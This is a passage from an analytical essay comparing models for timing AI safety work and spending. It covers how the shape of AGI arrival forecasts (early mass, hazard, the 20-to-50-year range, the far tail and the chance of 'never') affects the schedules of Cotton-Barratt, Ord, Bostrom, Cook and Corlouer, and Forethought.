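Eight estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had a median ratio of 0.22 between the probability of "soon" and that of "later". That puts only 18% of the 70-year probability in the first 20 years. His direct-value model then makes two adjustments:

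value of soon work / value of later work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The factor of 1.5 reflects that people today understand better what would help if AI came soon. The factor of 10 reflects that the problem will attract ten times as much work in total if AI comes later. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort, so an extra unit of work helps a tenth as much when ten times as much work is already being done. With both factors applied, early arrival has 18% of the probability but accounts for 77% of the value of extra work.

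Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work today attracts more work later. It multiplies the ratio of 0.22 by 3, the median estimate of how many times as much past work had gone into the later problem as into the earlier one. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

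More recent forecasts would remove the conflict. Interpolating between the adjusted quantiles in the previous section gives a ratio of about 0.7 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and about 1.25 for the 2023 researcher survey. If his other numbers stay the same, any ratio above one third would make both models favour early scenarios. But those other numbers date from 2015, and the AI safety field has grown a great deal since.

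Only the ratios between the probabilities within 70 years matter. The probability beyond 70 years can be 5% or 50% without affecting the result, as long as those ratios stay the same.

### Models that need no arrival distribution

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) reasons about timing without a formal model. Work done long before a risk arrives may address the wrong problem, which favours waiting. Training, recruitment and finding the right direction produce benefits for longer if they happen early. He guesses that specific research done too soon could have less than a tenth of the value of later research, and that early work on growth, such as training and recruitment, could have ten times as much.

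Ord's only timeline inputs are two survey medians, 2040 and 2050, and he concludes from them that most of the AI risk lies at least 25 to 35 years away. But a median leaves half of the probability on earlier dates. A commenter raised this problem that year, arguing that if AI might come in either 10 or 50 years, an early researcher contributes a larger share of all safety work in the 10-year case, so research now might be worthwhile even if 50 years is more likely. By 2026, as the first section showed, Ord was planning with the whole distribution.

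*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) studies when to launch a superintelligent system, given that waiting makes it safer but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The main models treat the time until AGI is available as known, with separate scenarios for 0, 5, 10 and 20 years. In many of them, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years between having AGI and deploying it. One version includes uncertainty about how dangerous the system is, with equal probability on seven risk levels from 1% to 99%.

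Leaving out the distribution is reasonable for the pause, because AGI already exists and its date is known by the time anyone has to decide whether to pause. The omission matters more where Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up development, because that decision comes before anyone knows how long development would otherwise take.

### How much the far tail can contribute

The payoff in Cook and Corlouer's model has a general form. With V(t) as the value that a plan achieves if the milestone arrives at time t, it is

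∫ f(t) e^(−δt) V(t) dt

For every arrival after some time T, the discount factor is at most e^(−δT), and V is at most its largest value, V_max. All those arrivals together have a probability of at most S(T). So

contribution of arrivals after T ≤ S(T) × e^(−δT) × V_max

Ord's 2026 forecast puts a 10% probability on AI arriving more than roughly 100 years from now. With a 2% discount rate, arrivals that late contribute at most 0.10 × e^(−2), or about 1.4%, of V_max. This limit falls from 6% to 0.07% as the discount rate δ rises from 0.5% to 5%, which is Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for δ.

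The actual contribution is usually smaller, since many of the arrivals come long after T. For the power law with a 12-year median, it is only about 0.4% of V_max even if V is always at its maximum. This also limits the error from stopping a calculation early. Cook and Corlouer optimise their schedules only up to 2100. Their 2050 curve has 14% of its probability after 2100, but the omitted arrivals can add at most 3% of V_max.

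However, the limit is a share of the maximum payoff, V_max, and the plan's total payoff may be far lower. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of success if the power-law arrival comes within a century and is certain to succeed if it comes later. The tail still contributes 0.4% of V_max, but that is now about 5% of the plan's total payoff.

Without a discount rate, the last 10% of Ord's probability can contribute at most 10% of V_max. If V can grow without limit, there is no such cap. A funder might, for example, value her post-AGI money in direct proportion to its amount, earn 5% a year and discount at 2%. For her, arrival in 100 years is worth 20 times as much as arrival today, and the last 10% of Ord's probability outweighs all the possible arrivals this decade combined. Her total expected value is finite under the exponential with a 12-year median, because the hazard of 5.8% exceeds the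 net growth of 3%, but infinite under the lognormal or the power law.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, capital grows even faster than this, but V is a probability of success and cannot exceed one. The cap on V and discounting together keep the tail from dominating.

### What each part of the curve decides

The timing models count probability in the next few years almost in full, because they discount it very little. The standard curves handle this period worst; a lognormal, for example, starts with a density of zero. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving real weight to the next few years would raise initial spending, though the later schedule would probably stay similar. A planner who takes near-term arrival seriously should therefore enter an early quantile as one of her two dates and check how much probability the fitted curve gives to the next two years.

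**Hazard.** The hazard determines whether to spend now or wait. Suppose each dollar buys research that is equally useful whenever AGI arrives, and any money left unspent at that point is useless. Waiting is then worthwhile only if investments earn more than

f(t) e^(−δt) / ∫ f(u) e^(−δu) du, with the integral running from t onwards

Without discounting, the required yearly return equals the hazard rate. With a 2% discount rate, the three curves with a 12-year median require the following returns.

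| Return needed to justify waiting | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.8% | 0% | 12.4% |
| After 12 years without arrival | 7.8% | 8.8% | 7.6% |

Cook and Corlouer assume a long-run return of 8.5%. At that rate, a funder who believes the power law should spend now, while one who believes the lognormal should save, even though the two distributions have the same median. If AGI had still not arrived in 12 years, the first funder would prefer to save and the second would narrowly prefer to spend. In practice, diminishing returns would spread the spending out, but the two distributions would still shift its timing in opposite directions.

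In these models, the funder follows her schedule until AGI arrives. She has no reason to revise it just because time has passed without AGI, since that only scales up the rest of her forecast distribution. She should recalculate when other evidence changes the distribution's shape.

At a 2% discount rate, an arrival 20 years away keeps 67% of its weight, and one 50 years away keeps 37%. Each of the three curves has between 18% and 26% of its probability in the range from 20 to 50 years. Slow investments, such as recruiting students or Benson-Tilsen's plan, get most of their value from this range. The largest disagreements between published forecasts that remain after discounting are also in this range.

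Moving the last tenth of the probability from 2130 to 3000 barely changes a timing model's answer if the funder discounts future payoffs and the payoff has a ceiling. Without discounting or a ceiling, the answer may depend entirely on this far tail, which no survey question has measured.

The possibility that the milestone never arrives adds nothing to the payoff integral. Raising its probability from zero to 20%, and scaling the other probabilities down in proportion, multiplies the payoff of every schedule by 0.8. The best schedule stays the same, but the whole programme becomes less attractive relative to other uses of the money.

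A planner needs to remove the probability of "never" before fitting a lognormal, because a lognormal assigns all its probability to finite dates. A lognormal fitted to the median and 75% point of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's published conditional forecast has a 90% point of about 2086. With the adjusted dates, which leave 20% for "never" and everything after 2099, the 90% point is about 2152. The later date results from counting some of the panel's probability that AGI never arrives as probability that it arrives in the 22nd century.

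### Weighting dates by influence

V(t) can also vary because a planner has more influence over some futures than others. She should then plan for f(t) × V(t), which may have a very different shape from her forecast, f(t). Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, for example, shifts weight towards early arrival.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether the shift always goes that way. The note compares futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each is. Short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but longer ones allow time to train researchers, invest money and learn which strategies work.

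The value of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Forethought estimates that this value is 30–50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. The 2035 value is also 55–90% higher than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. These are rough judgements from a research note that Forethought presents as rough.

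Suppose a planner gives the three dates probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, and could reduce the risk of takeover equally in each. With values of 0.7, 1 and 0.6 for the future, her planning weights become 22%, 56% and 22%. If she is an experienced researcher who could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the others, they become 36%, 46% and 18%. Two people with the same forecast can therefore have good reasons to plan for different years. Forethought thinks people who can do direct work immediately should focus on the early end of a range from 2 to 10 years, and funders on the late end. It favours timelines of more than 10 years for efforts to improve the future in other ways.

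Cook and Corlouer found that influence can matter more than the forecast in determining the best spending plan. In one case with a 2030 median, the best plan is to save money in case AI arrives later, because the chance of success now is only 0.1% and a few decades of preparation could raise it steeply. In another case, with a 2050 median, the best plan is to spend heavily at once, because research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence fades or soon becomes expensive.

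None of these arguments gives much weight to the far tail. Forethought's latest date is 2045, and Cotton-Barratt's last period ends after 70 years. For the 22nd century to matter to a planner who discounts at 2%, she would need more than seven times as much influence over arrivals a century away as over arrivals now, just to offset the discount.

In the table below, a feature is "used" if a model takes it from a forecast, people's estimates or dates the user enters. It is "assumed" if it comes from the curve or the modeller, and "dropped" if it has no effect.

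| Model | Median | Early mass | Hazard | 20 to 50 years | Far tail | Never mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | used | used in the main 2030 case, otherwise assumed | assumed | used in the 2040 and 2050 cases, otherwise assumed | assumed; schedule stops at 2100 | assumed to be zero |
| Cook | used | used | assumed | used | assumed | assumed to be zero |
| Dickens | used | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed, then dropped after 200 years | assumed to be zero |
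| Benson-Tilsen | assumed | assumed | assumed constant | assumed | assumed | assumed to be zero |
| Cotton-Barratt | dropped | used, as one 20-year period | dropped | used, as part of a 50-year period | dropped | dropped |
| Ord (2014) | used | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Bostrom | replaced by fixed dates | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Forethought | replaced by three dates | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
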